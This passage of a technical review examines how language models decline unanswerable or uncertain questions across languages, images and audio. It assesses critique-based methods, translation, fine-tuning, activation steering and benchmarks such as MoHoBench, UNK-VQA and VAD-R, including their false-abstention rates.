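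A low Gini coefficient can also mean that a method is equally bad in every language. A method with an abstain accuracy of 0.3 in every language would have a perfect coefficient of 0. The coefficient should therefore appear beside the accuracy scores.

### Why conflicting critiques help

To find out why related languages help, the researchers had GPT-4 translate the critiques into English and classify each set as similar, complementary, conflicting or unrelated. Critiques in one language were similar about 3.5 times as often as critiques in several languages. Related languages produced about 25% more conflicting sets, and abstain accuracy was highest when the critiques conflicted.

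Feng and colleagues suggest that conflict between critiques helps the model reflect. The conflict may also just be a sign that the answer is wrong, in which case abstaining will usually be correct. Both explanations require critiques that differ in content. When Feng and colleagues translated a single critique into several related languages, ChatGPT's abstain accuracy in low-resource languages fell from 0.443 to 0.373, so the benefit doesn't come simply from reading several languages.

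A second model can supply the differing views. When GPT-4 answered the MMLU questions and Aya-13B wrote the critiques, abstain accuracy in low-resource languages rose from 0.678 to 0.715. It rose by about 10 points in Telugu but barely changed in Marathi. In high-resource languages, it fell from 0.785 to 0.760, although Vietnamese improved by 11 points. Aya-13B was much weaker than GPT-4 overall, but it was built for many languages. A developer could try having a small multilingual model critique a current frontier model's answers.

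### When the critiques are wrong

A mistaken critique may lead the model to reject a correct answer. *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent this by measuring how much the critiques change the model's verdict on whether its answer is true or false. The model first gives this verdict three times without critiques. It then writes three critiques in each related language and gives a verdict after each one.

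The method compares these verdicts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. For distributions p and q with average m, it is ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m). Two divergences matter:

- The direct effect is the divergence between the verdicts without critiques and a fair coin.
- The indirect effect is the divergence between the verdicts with critiques and those without.

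If the direct effect is at least as large as the indirect effect in every language, the system takes a majority vote of the verdicts without critiques. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote of all the verdicts with critiques.

In one example, the model gave a wrong answer to a Chinese question about complex numbers. Its three verdicts on that answer were true, false and true without critiques, and false, false and true with critiques in Chinese. Sun and colleagues convert these counts into smoothed probabilities of "true" of 0.583 and 0.417. Because the indirect effect (0.0137) is larger than the direct effect (0.0034), the critiques determine the outcome and the system correctly abstains. One of the two critiques that rejected the answer also got the mathematics wrong, though its verdict was right.

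As described, this comparison cannot filter out bad critiques, because it never changes the decision. Suppose the model leans towards "true" without critiques and towards "false" with them. The two distributions are then on opposite sides of the fair coin, so the first is further from the second than from the coin. The indirect effect is therefore larger, and the system uses the verdicts made with critiques. If both sets of verdicts lean the same way, the decision is the same whichever set the system uses.

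The same reasoning applies to several languages. The system ignores the critiques only if the verdicts with critiques in every language lean the same way as those without, and in that case a combined vote of the verdicts with critiques gives the same result. *CausalAbstain* therefore amounts to a majority vote of the verdicts with critiques, provided the number of verdicts per language is odd, as it was in the experiments.

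Sun and colleagues tested that plain vote as a separate method, and it scored slightly lower than the full method, for example 0.726 against 0.738 for GPT-4o on MMLU and 0.522 against 0.545 for Aya-13B. The two should make identical decisions, so the difference probably comes from random sampling or from a software detail that the description leaves out. A gain of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

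The table compares the full method with Feng and colleagues' related critiques. The scores are averages over eight languages, from Chinese and Italian to Nepali and Kannada. (The first figure for Aya-13B on both tests, and for ChatGPT on MMLU, is the average of two published group scores.)

| Model | MMLU, related critiques → *CausalAbstain* | HellaSwag, related critiques → *CausalAbstain* |
|---|---|---|
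| Aya-13B | 0.550 → 0.545 | 0.528 → 0.612 |
| ChatGPT | 0.521 → 0.567 | 0.548 → 0.583 |
| GPT-4o | 0.725 → 0.738 | 0.730 → 0.754 |

GPT-4o's gain on MMLU is only 1.3 points, about the same as the difference between the full method and the plain vote. All of the gain came from the low-resource languages, where the average rose from 0.660 to 0.687. Sun and colleagues also used 100 held-out questions to pick the best set of related languages for each language, which may have given their method an advantage.

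The critiques themselves seem to help. When GPT-4o voted three times without critiques, it scored 0.685 on MMLU, about four points less than with the plain vote on critiques. Asking for a separate verdict after each critique and then voting is a sensible improvement on a single final judgement, and a developer can do this without computing any divergences.

### Answering in several languages

*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) has the model answer in several languages instead of criticising one answer. The method translates a multiple-choice question into six other languages, has the model answer each version, and translates the answers back. It keeps the answer that is most similar to the others on average, but abstains if the others don't resemble it closely enough.

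The headline result, a 71.2% improvement in Bengali, compares two different models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.245 answering directly, and Gemma 2 27B scored 0.4195 using the pipeline. Without the pipeline, Gemma scored 0.155, so its own improvement was larger than 71.2%. But guessing among four options would score about 0.25, which makes both starting points suspiciously low. Duwal's software marked an answer as right if its text was similar enough to the correct option, and it may have missed some correct answers.

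The score itself is also a problem. Duwal calls it effective accuracy, and calculates it by multiplying abstain accuracy by the share of questions answered. Consider two imaginary models:

- A model knows 62% of the answers and abstains perfectly. Its abstain accuracy is 1 and it answers 62% of the questions, so it scores 0.62. If it had never abstained, it would also have scored 0.62.
- A model gets every question wrong. If it always answers, it scores 0. If it abstains on a random half, its abstain accuracy is 0.5 and it answers half the questions, so it scores 0.25.

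The measure therefore gives no credit for perfect abstention and rewards random abstention by a model that would get every question wrong. It can still show some gains in answer accuracy. If a model would get a share r of the questions right, its highest possible effective accuracy is ((1 + r)/2)², which it reaches by answering all the questions it would get right and half of the rest. In English, Gemma 2 27B went from 0.62 to 0.716. With r at 0.62, the limit is 0.656, so at least some of the gain must come from more correct answers. Polling several languages seems to have made the model more accurate, but these scores can't show whether it also abstains better.

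The best score with the pipeline also beat the best direct score in Swahili (by 20.1%) and Indonesian (by 21.4%), but was lower in Japanese (by 11.6%) and Yoruba (by 24.6%). Duwal attributes the Yoruba result to poor translation. Each score is based on 200 questions, and Duwal chose the cut-offs for abstaining using the same runs, which makes the pipeline look somewhat better than it would on new questions.

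Consensus also fails when a model makes the same mistake in every language. *FirmCORe* (2026), a test of reasoning about partnerships between companies, compared answers in two languages. Qwen3.6-27B gave the same wrong answer in both for 21.5% of the pairs, and Gemma3-12B did so for 38.8%. A system that accepted any answer on which the two languages agreed would have given the user all of these wrong answers.

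Agreement between languages may be safer as one condition among several. On mathematics problems, *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) used answers from two other languages to choose among the answers a model had already given in the target language. With Qwen3-8B, this corrected 24 wrong answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. When both other languages had to support the chosen answer, the method kept 22 of the corrections and made 2 correct answers wrong. The method always chose an answer, but a developer could have the system abstain when the languages don't agree.

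Asking a model the same question several times in one language may reveal much of the same uncertainty as comparing its answers across languages. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) sampled ten responses to each question and found that the more often a model repeated its most common answer in one language, the more likely it was to give the same answer in another. Before paying for translations, a developer should check whether disagreement between languages catches errors that repeated sampling in the user's language misses.

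### Translating into English first

The simplest alternative is to translate the question into English and have the model work in English. In Feng and colleagues' study, the English decision method translated the question only to decide whether to abstain, not to answer it. With GPT-4, it came within 1.6 points of related critiques on HellaSwag in low-resource languages, and within 5.7 points on MMLU.

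Translating the answer as well avoids one of the faults described earlier, where the model decides to answer because it can answer correctly in English, then gives a wrong answer in Persian. If the model both decides whether to answer and writes the answer in English, the decision applies to the answer the user receives in translation. This method still misses facts that the model can recall only in Persian.

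The best recent evidence for translation comes from *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested three commercial systems on 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages. The systems return a probability for each option in a fixed list. If the top option had a probability of at least 0.9, the software acted on it. Otherwise it passed the request to a person, which is a form of abstention. When a request asked Siri for the time, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna identified it correctly in all three of the following languages, but with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker got an automatic reply.

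The language gap persists in 2026 systems. Of the requests it classified correctly, gpt-6-luna still passed 28% to a person in English and 49% in Swahili, which are its false abstention rates. Among requests that a system got right in both languages, the three systems acted on the English version 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. Translating the requests into English beforehand reduced this difference to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

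Translation didn't fully close the gap between English and other languages. When Yao and colleagues gave each language its own cut-off, aiming for a 5% error rate in automatic replies, the share of requests the systems could handle was 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language. Translation narrowed that lead for two of the three systems.

The requests in that test were originally English, which may favour translating them back, so Yao and colleagues also used requests that native speakers had written in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. Translating these requests into English by machine raised gpt-6-luna's accuracy from 84% to 89% and the share of requests it handled from 60% to 78%. The share handled rose in all five languages, including Yoruba, where Duwal's older translation system had done badly.

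Translation also helps when the model misreads the question. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B a reliable English translation of each mathematics problem at the start of its reasoning. Its accuracy on the easiest Swahili problems rose from 29.3% to 88.0%. They then trained a detector for misunderstandings and translated only the problems it flagged, about 20% of the total. Average accuracy over ten languages rose from 81.1% to 88.0%, compared with 89.4% when every problem was translated. They did not test abstention, but they point out that a system could also decline to answer the flagged questions.

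Questions about local matters are a harder case. *MSQA* (2026) collected factual questions from sources in each language instead of translating them from English. Its audit found direct English-language evidence for the answers to only 43 of 913 non-English questions. Translating the questions into English gave only modest gains.

### Training in several languages

These methods all require extra work for every question, whereas training is done only once. The most direct way to train the model is to repeat IDK fine-tuning in each language, with labels based on the model's own answers in that language. This requires questions with known answers, which are scarce in languages such as Khmer.

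*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement for safety training. The method adds a consistency loss to ordinary training in one language. This loss pushes the model's internal vectors for a prompt and its translations towards the same line. The developer needs translated prompts, but no model responses in the low-resource languages. The paper reports safer behaviour across languages with limited effect on the model's general usefulness.

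*MPO* (2025) has a similar goal. It measures how strongly a model prefers a safe reply to an unsafe one in its best language, then trains it to prefer safe replies equally strongly in other languages. It outperformed earlier methods on versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but again only on safety.

There are no published results on abstention for either method, and Li and Gu's comparison of training directions suggested that safety refusal is a poor stand-in for it. The reasoning behind these methods also applies only partly to abstention. *MPO* justifies copying behaviour between languages by arguing that safety guidelines are universal. That argument extends to unanswerable questions, but not to questions whose answers the model doesn't know, because a model's knowledge varies between languages.

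A developer who tries consistency training for abstention should therefore start with unanswerable questions. Unknown questions should either be left out of the training set or labeled separately for each language.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning only in well-resourced languages barely improved accuracy, if at all, but left models miscalibrated, so their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty in each target word, reduced the problem without any low-resource data. It is easy to add to English abstention training, although the study measured calibration, not abstention.

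### What each method costs, and when to use it

The table counts a full run for one question, including the original answer:

| Method | Model calls | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check without critiques | 2 | None |
| Three related critiques | 5 | None |
| *CausalAbstain*, one language | 10 | None |
| *CausalAbstain*, three languages | 22 | None |
| *MKA*, six languages | 6 | 6 translations of the question and 6 of the answers |
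| Translating into English first | 1 | 2 translations |
| Probe | 1 | Access to the model's activations |

Sun and colleagues give lower figures for their method than the table does, with 4 calls for one language and 10 for three. Their figures match the number of answers and critiques alone. The table also counts the verdicts, because the 5 calls listed for related critiques include a final verdict.

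Three critiques may not be the best number. With critiques in randomly chosen languages, Aya-13B's abstain accuracy on MMLU in low-resource languages was 0.469 with one critique, 0.583 with three and 0.500 with five. Feng and colleagues say that performance levels off at three, but these scores fall after three, which looks more like noise. A developer should try one or two critiques before using three.

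Current models may not need feedback in related languages. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models how confident they were before and after answering, and found that translating the questions changed GPT-5.4's calibration only slightly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got somewhat worse on factual recall. No published study seems to have repeated the comparison of critique languages on models this recent, so the gains seen with GPT-4 and Aya-13B may not carry over to them.

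If a prompt that invites abstention doesn't close the gap, the best next step is translation into English, provided that the translations are good and the questions aren't mainly about local people, places or institutions. Translation is cheap and has the strongest recent evidence. The system should both decide whether to answer and write its answer in English, and the developer should check both abstention rates in the original language.

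Critiques in related languages make more sense when translation is poor or the questions are about local topics. The developer should choose languages that the model handles well, get a separate verdict after each critique and take a majority vote. The extra languages are worth using only if the result beats both always abstaining and using the same number of critiques in the user's own language.

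If the model's activations are available, a probe could need far less computation than critiques. *Shared Doubt* (2026) trained one to estimate confidence in answers, and it did better than several other kinds of confidence estimate in languages it hadn't been trained on. The most useful information was again in the middle layers. Probes for some other models have transferred badly, so a small labelled test in the target language is still necessary.

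Consistency training is worth considering for a developer who serves many languages and can fine-tune the model, but for now it is an experiment.

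## Unanswerable questions about images

If someone photographs a kitchen with no kettle and asks a model what colour the kettle is, the model should reply that it can't see one. A model that abstains well in English text may already tend to say when an answer is missing. But it also has to work out from the picture that there is no kettle, and training on text gives it no practice at that. No published experiment seems to have trained a model to abstain using only text and then tested it on photographs. Most of the evidence is therefore about how well models abstain on images and what changes that.

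### What makes a visual question unanswerable

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, illustrate several kinds of unanswerable question with a photo of elephants gathered by water. Questions about a photo like this could be unanswerable for four reasons:

- Missing object: the question asks what the zookeeper is holding, but there is no zookeeper.
- False premise: the question describes the scene as a snowy tundra in a blizzard.
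- Missing context: the question asks why the elephants have gathered, which the photo doesn't show.
- Vague reference: the question asks about "the thing", which could be almost anything in the picture.

Zhu and colleagues also include subjective or philosophical questions, such as whether the scene evokes the interconnectedness of living things. It is less clear that a model should abstain on these, since a person might reasonably offer an opinion. These questions make up a third of the test, so they greatly affect its scores.

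The evidence may also be in the picture but not clear enough to use. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) covers spatial questions where one object hides another, or where the camera angle gives a misleading impression of where things are in the room. When the angle was misleading, the model usually answered from positions in the flat picture and rarely abstained. It still did so when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options and allowed "unsure" as a one-word reply.

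Poor visibility makes it hard to tell unanswerable questions from unknown ones. A question about a street sign in a photo is unanswerable if nobody could read the sign, and unknown if a person can read it but the model can't. The model should abstain in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a tester needs both a human check of the picture and the model's best guess.

### The main tests

Early work treated abstention mainly as a matter of confidence. In selective visual question answering, which Spencer Whitehead and colleagues studied in 2022, the system answers only when its confidence is high enough. Researchers compare its coverage (the share of questions it answers) with its risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). This suits questions that have an answer the model may get wrong, but it can fail on unanswerable ones, because a model can be confident about the colour of a kettle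 that isn't in the image.

Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *UNK-VQA*, altered ordinary pairs of photos and questions to make the questions unanswerable. They changed a noun in the question (such as "bridge" to "tunnel"), negated the question, swapped the photo for a similar one, masked the relevant object, or covered it with another part of the picture. More than 4,000 crowdworkers then labelled about 10,000 of the altered pairs, with at least three people checking each. Some questions could still be answered, and 35.7% of those kept their original answer. The answerable questions make good controls, because a model can't score well by declining everything that looks altered.

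*Unsolvable Problem Detection* has three parts. In the first, the right answer is missing from the options. In the second, the options don't fit the question, and in the third, the question doesn't fit the photo. Each unsolvable problem is an altered version of a solvable one.

*MoHoBench* is larger, with 12,158 unanswerable questions about 2,334 images, but it has no answerable questions for comparison. The 28 models that Zhu and colleagues tested declined to answer only 21.3% of the questions on average, ranging from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision. Larger models were only slightly more likely to abstain, and Phi-3.5-Vision, with 4.2 billion parameters, declined 30%.

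These rates are probably lower than they would be on a typical set of unanswerable questions. Zhu and colleagues gave the candidate questions to five strong models and kept only those that at least three of the models tried to answer. In that first run, the five models therefore declined at most 40% of the kept questions on average. The test is good for comparing versions of one model but a poor guide to how often models abstain in everyday use.

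Recent scores on the two older tests come from Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*. They tested LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, a small open model, with and without a prompt telling it to reply "unanswerable" if the image didn't support an answer:

| Test | Solvable questions answered correctly, no prompt → prompt | Unsolvable questions declined, no prompt → prompt |
|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 37.5% → 6.1% | 33.2% → 93.8% |
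| Right option missing | 81.1% → 75.7% | 32.3% → 56.1% |
| Options don't fit the question | 78.8% → 73.8% | 65.3% → 87.2% |
| Question doesn't fit the photo | 76.3% → 63.0% | 78.1% → 97.1% |

On UNK-VQA, the prompt nearly tripled correct abstentions but also cut correct answers by about five-sixths. The same prompt did much less damage on *Unsolvable Problem Detection*. One plausible reason is that a photo from an unrelated question is easy to spot, whereas the answerable and unanswerable questions in UNK-VQA look very similar.

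(Hasanov and colleagues also report how often the model got both versions of a problem right, but those figures don't fit with the ones above. If it was right on 78.8% of the solvable versions and 65.3% of the unsolvable ones, it must have been right on both for at least 44.1% of the pairs. The published figure is 37.2%, so it probably comes from a stricter way of scoring.)

Some of these tests can be solved without looking at the picture. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) trained a classifier to predict answerability from only the question and its options. The classifier was 99.8% accurate when the right option was missing and 98.1% accurate when the options didn't fit the question. The first result shows a flaw in the test, since finding out whether the right option is missing should require looking at the picture. The second is expected because the mismatch is in the text,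 so that part of the test measures text abstention even though it includes a picture.

On UNK-VQA, the text classifier did no better than always predicting "unanswerable", so UNK-VQA is the safer choice for training a model and for checking whether the training worked. A model trained on *Unsolvable Problem Detection* could learn the shortcut and only appear to have learned to abstain.

### Models often detect the problem but answer anyway

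He and Chen built their own test, VAD-R, to avoid these shortcuts. It has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. One model wrote candidate questions, and the researchers dropped those that a text-only classifier could correctly label as answerable or unanswerable. A second model then checked the unanswerable ones against the photos. A human expert reviewed 100 of the final questions and found 93 correctly labelled.

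He and Chen first asked 11 models the questions directly, with no hint that some had no answer. They then asked the same models to judge whether each question could be answered reliably from the image:

| Models and prompt | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, asked directly | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Eight open models, asked to judge | 78.0% | 22.8% |
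| Three closed models, asked directly | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Three closed models, asked to judge | 94.9% | 31.6% |

The judgement prompt made the models much better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. For the closed models, the gap between the correct and false abstention rates grew from 14 percentage points to 63. Without the prompt, even the closed models answered about five in six unanswerable questions. This is some of the best recent evidence about commercial models, though the figures are averages over three models and could hide large differences between them.

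When asked to judge whether questions were answerable, the closed models called nearly a third of the answerable ones unanswerable. Some of these judgements may be reasonable disagreements, because 44% of the questions involve counting, often of small or overlapping objects, and the prompt asked whether a viewer could answer "reliably". The false abstentions are still a serious problem, because a product that used this prompt would withhold many correct answers.

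He and Chen also looked for the signal inside the models. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they found the direction in the activations that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions when the model was judging them. The same direction separated the questions with an AUROC of 0.90 when the model was about to answer directly, compared with 0.92 when it was judging them. The information was therefore available even when the model went on to answer, and the same was often true for unanswerable mathematics problems in text.

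To make the model act on this signal, the researchers trained it to write a one-letter decision, "A" for answerable or "U" for unanswerable, before its reply. The training combined ordinary imitation of example responses with a classifier on the internal signal and two penalties, one if the two letters' scores were too close together and one if the rest of the reply didn't fit the chosen letter. The share of VAD-R questions on which the 3-billion-parameter model correctly chose to answer or abstain rose from 56.7% to 86.3%. Imitation alone, using responses in the same format, reached 76.7%.

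The improvement barely carried over to other images. The gap between the correct and false abstention rates can be calculated from the published recall figures:

| Test | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-R, the kind of question used in training | 13.3 points | 72.7 points |
| TUBench, which includes geometry, tables and code | 4.6 points | 12.2 points |
| UNK-VQA | 6.5 points | 6.9 points |

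He and Chen describe this as effective generalisation because their model scored higher than the other small models they compared. But on UNK-VQA, training barely helped the model tell which questions to decline. If abstention training on one set of photographs transfers this poorly to another, a developer shouldn't assume without testing that text training will transfer to photographs.

### How to test transfer from text

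The most direct test is the before-and-after design described earlier, with abstention training in text only and both abstention rates measured on photographs.

A second test could locate the failure by asking the same question about a photograph and a written description of it. If the model says there is no kettle when given the description but invents a colour for one when given the photo, its abstaining in text hasn't carried over to the photo. If it invents a colour in both cases, the problem isn't specific to images.

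The description has to be detailed, because a photo may contain an answer that a short caption leaves out. Each question would also need separate labels for the photo and the text. Much of the material already exists, because the photographs in VAD-R come from DOCCI, a collection with detailed written descriptions.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a habit of abstaining learned from text won't be enough for images. Zhu and colleagues gave five models 1,000 unanswerable questions with the original photos and then with degraded copies. The wording stayed the same, but adding visual noise generally made the models abstain less often. Reducing the contrast had mixed effects. A model that abstained sensibly should have become more cautious as the picture got worse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a noisy picture still contains enough recognisable detail to make the model overconfident.

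Researchers have studied transfer from text to images more directly for safety refusal than for saying "I don't know". In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) calculated a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful text requests that it refused and on harmless ones that it accepted. Strengthening this direction also made models refuse unsafe images more often, although the researchers had found it using only text.

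Steering could also make a model refuse safe images. Steering one layer of Gemma 3 led it to refuse 96.4% of them. The activations for both safe and unsafe images lay towards the refusal side. D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average activation for randomly coloured images, much as mean shifting corrected the position of Khmer questions. Their full method also adjusted the strength of the steering and did not steer inputs that appeared safe. With Qwen3-VL, it raised the refusal rate from 14.2% to 78.5% for unsafe images and from 0.1% to 2.2% for safe ones. Without the correction, another model, Molmo2, refused 99.2% of safe images.

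This evidence concerns only safety refusal, which Li and Gu found was largely unrelated to abstention in Qwen3-4B. A researcher could apply the same method to abstention by finding a direction for it in text, correcting for the average effect of an image, and testing whether that direction separates answerable from unanswerable questions about photographs.

### Refusals with different reasons

Counting refusals doesn't show whether a model declined for the right reason. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, took 900 *MoHoBench* questions about 176 images and sorted the responses of three open models into four groups:

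- an attempted answer, even a hedged one
- an evidence-based refusal, which points to something like a missing detail, a false premise or an unclear reference
- a safety refusal, which treats the request as harmful
- a generic refusal, which gives neither reason

The judge, a Qwen3.5 model, also flagged responses that both refused and answered, such as "I can't tell what they are celebrating, but it's a birthday party." These labels describe the reason the tested model gives. A model could learn to say every time that the image lacks the needed information, and the judge might still count the responses as evidence-based.

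Without extra instructions, InternVL3-2B refused 13.9% of the questions, InternVL3-8B refused 26.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 34.7%. None of the refusals were for safety, and about a third were generic.

Refusal rates varied widely by type of question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 71.3% of the questions with false premises but only 17.3% of the vague ones and 6.2% of the subjective ones. Leaving out the subjective questions, where refusing is hardest to justify, raises the three models' overall rates to 20%, 39% and 49%. These rates are still low, but they are a fairer measure of how the models handle questions that the image can't settle.

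### Small changes to the instructions

Suresh and colleagues then added one of three instructions, either before or after the question. The first told the model to refuse if the image didn't provide enough evidence, and to explain why. The second told it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. All the questions were harmless, so this instruction shows the effect of merely mentioning refusal. The third told it to refuse questions that "should not be answered", without specifying which.

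The table shows total refusal rates, with the instruction before the question and then after it:

| Model | No instruction | Evidence | Safety | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9%, 33.3% | 27.1%, 24.2% | 55.3%, 47.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4%, 57.3% | 32.9%, 26.8% | 57.4%, 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0%, 79.9% | 33.1%, 32.3% | 56.2%, 62.0% |

The evidence instruction raised the refusal rate by 19 to 45 percentage points. It worked better when placed before the question for the two InternVL models and after it for Qwen, so developers should try both positions with their own model.

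Moving the evidence instruction changed the decision to answer or refuse on 14% to 24% of the questions. Some of these changes cancelled out. When the instruction moved to the end, InternVL3-8B answered 98 questions it had previously refused and refused 25 it had previously answered, so its overall refusal rate fell by only 8 points. If a model samples its replies at random, some decisions will change even when the prompt doesn't, so a tester should first run the same prompt twice.

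The safety instruction almost doubled InternVL3-2B's refusals, although only 12 of its 900 responses in each position cited safety. Most of the additional refusals cited a problem with the image or gave no clear reason. Just mentioning refusal seems to have made this small model refuse more often, which could also explain part of the evidence instruction's effect. The safety instruction had much less effect on InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the content of the instruction clearly mattered for them.

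### Post-training

The researchers also trained each model on 10,000 *MoHoBench* examples, using images that weren't in the test. They compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model.
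- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains the model to reproduce the better response while also penalising the worse one, without a frozen copy.
- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) compares the average probability per token of the two responses, also without a frozen copy.

Refusal rates without any added instruction were:

| Model | Before training | Supervised | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
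|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

The experiment doesn't show why DPO affected the three models so differently, but the way the methods work suggests an explanation. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO train the model to write the example abstentions, so they push every model towards abstaining. DPO and SimPO only raise the probability of one response relative to another.

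Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving a particular wrong answer and a 0.1% chance of giving the example abstention. Training could cut the chance of the wrong answer to 0.1% without making the abstention any more likely. The two responses would then be equally likely, a hundredfold improvement in their ratio, but the model could give a different wrong answer instead. Whether DPO or SimPO leads the model to abstain therefore depends partly on what else it was likely to say.

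The training settings probably matter at least as much as the model. Zhu and colleagues also applied SimPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its refusal rate on *MoHoBench* reached 99.6%, compared with 38.9% here. With DPO, their two InternVL2.5 models reached 89% and 97%. Their training data and test samples differed from those used here, and their settings may have too, so the weak results in the table don't show that SimPO is a poor way to teach abstention.

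High refusal rates don't guarantee good responses, because a model can refuse and answer in the same response. Up to 30.8% of a model's responses did this after supervised fine-tuning, and up to 33.2% did with ORPO. A user who reads "I can't tell, but it's a birthday party" may well remember only the answer. Even if every mixed response counts as a failure, supervised fine-tuning produced clear refusals on at least 60% to 77% of the questions when there was no added instruction.

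The reasons may also have become formulaic. After supervised fine-tuning, Suresh and colleagues' judge classed nearly all the refusals as evidence-based. But Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the quality of the reasons out of 10, and found that supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average from 6.99 to 3.10. A score of 3 or less means the model gave no reason. Models trained this way may learn to decline without working out what is missing.

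### Steering the models towards abstention

Suresh and colleagues also tried activation steering. They used a separate set of 5,000 questions, averaging the activations for the questions the model had refused and subtracting the average for the ones it had answered. They balanced the types of question in the two groups so that the resulting direction wouldn't just separate false premises from subjective questions. They then added this direction to the activations at the end of the prompt and at each step of the reply.

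Steering raised refusals in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 20 of them. The researchers had found the direction using questions with no added instruction, so it carried over to new prompts. Steering had the least effect on subjective questions.

Any disturbance to a model might change how often it refuses, so the researchers compared the real direction with two controls. One was a random direction of the same size. The other was calculated in the same way as the real direction, but after shuffling the "answered" and "refused" labels within each type of question. Neither control clearly increased refusals. The real direction led to 4.9 to 11.9 points more refusals than the controls across the two prompts used for the comparison.

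Those differences slightly overstate the benefit, because the controls sometimes reduced refusals. For InternVL3-2B with the evidence instruction, the real direction produced 11.9 points more refusals than the random one, but only 8.3 points more than the unsteered model. The researchers also tested only one random and one shuffled direction for each model, and testing several more would strengthen the comparison.

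Steering had a smaller effect than a good instruction, and it requires access to the model's activations. Hasanov and colleagues got a similarly modest result with LLaVA by steering along a few features linked to abstaining and answering. On UNK-VQA, correct abstentions rose from 33.2% to 50.3%, while correct answers fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. They took the features from a different set of photographs, which makes the result better evidence of transfer, although they tuned the layer and strength for each test.

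Their method also did poorly on questions that were unsolvable because the right option was missing. The model declined only 40.9% of them. Withholding answers when the model was uncertain raised that rate to 82.1%, but reduced correct answers on the solvable versions from 81.1% to 58.4%.

### Whether the models decline questions they could answer

Suresh and colleagues report no sign of indiscriminate refusal. After post-training, none of the models refused to explain what was in any of the 176 images. The steered models also answered all 704 description requests, four differently worded ones per image. On 650 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems with images, post-training changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +0.9 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

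These controls rule out a model that refuses everything, but a model could still pass them after learning to decline nearly every open question about an ordinary photo, answerable or not. A request to describe a photo almost always has an acceptable response, and MMMU questions are mostly multiple-choice problems, often about diagrams or charts, which are very different from the open questions about everyday photos in *MoHoBench*.

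Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matched answerable questions, so they could measure only the correct abstention rate. The false abstention rate for ordinary questions about photographs remains unknown. Results with other models are concerning. LLaVA lost most of its correct answers on UNK-VQA when given a prompt similar to Suresh and colleagues' evidence instruction, and the closed models in He and Chen's study rejected nearly a third of the answerable questions when asked to judge them.

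Proper answerable controls would ask about the same photos as the unanswerable questions. For example, a tester who asks why the elephants have gathered could also ask how many are standing in the water. A question that wrongly mentions a blizzard could be paired with one that describes the weather correctly. People would need to check that the photo answers each control, and the tester would give credit only for correct answers.

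Writing 900 such controls would take time, but a developer could start with the answerable questions in UNK-VQA and VAD-R. If a trained model refuses 95% of unanswerable questions but also half of these answerable ones, the training has mostly made it reluctant to answer questions about photographs.

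## Unanswerable questions about speech, music and sound

A question about a recording may be unanswerable because the speaker never mentions the relevant fact or because noise covers the crucial word. Other questions are about things that sound doesn't convey, such as the colour of a barking dog.

A transcript of speech keeps nearly everything that matters for a question about what someone said, so researchers can give one model the recording and another the transcript, a comparison that photographs don't allow. If only the model with the transcript abstains, the recording must have contained enough information for a model to abstain.

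### The same passages as audio and as text

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with two systems. Qwen2-Audio, an open model with 7 billion parameters, processes the recording directly. In the other system, a cascade, Whisper transcribes the recording and a text model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers from the transcript. The researchers tested each system with a plain prompt and with one that added an instruction to say so if the audio didn't contain the answer.

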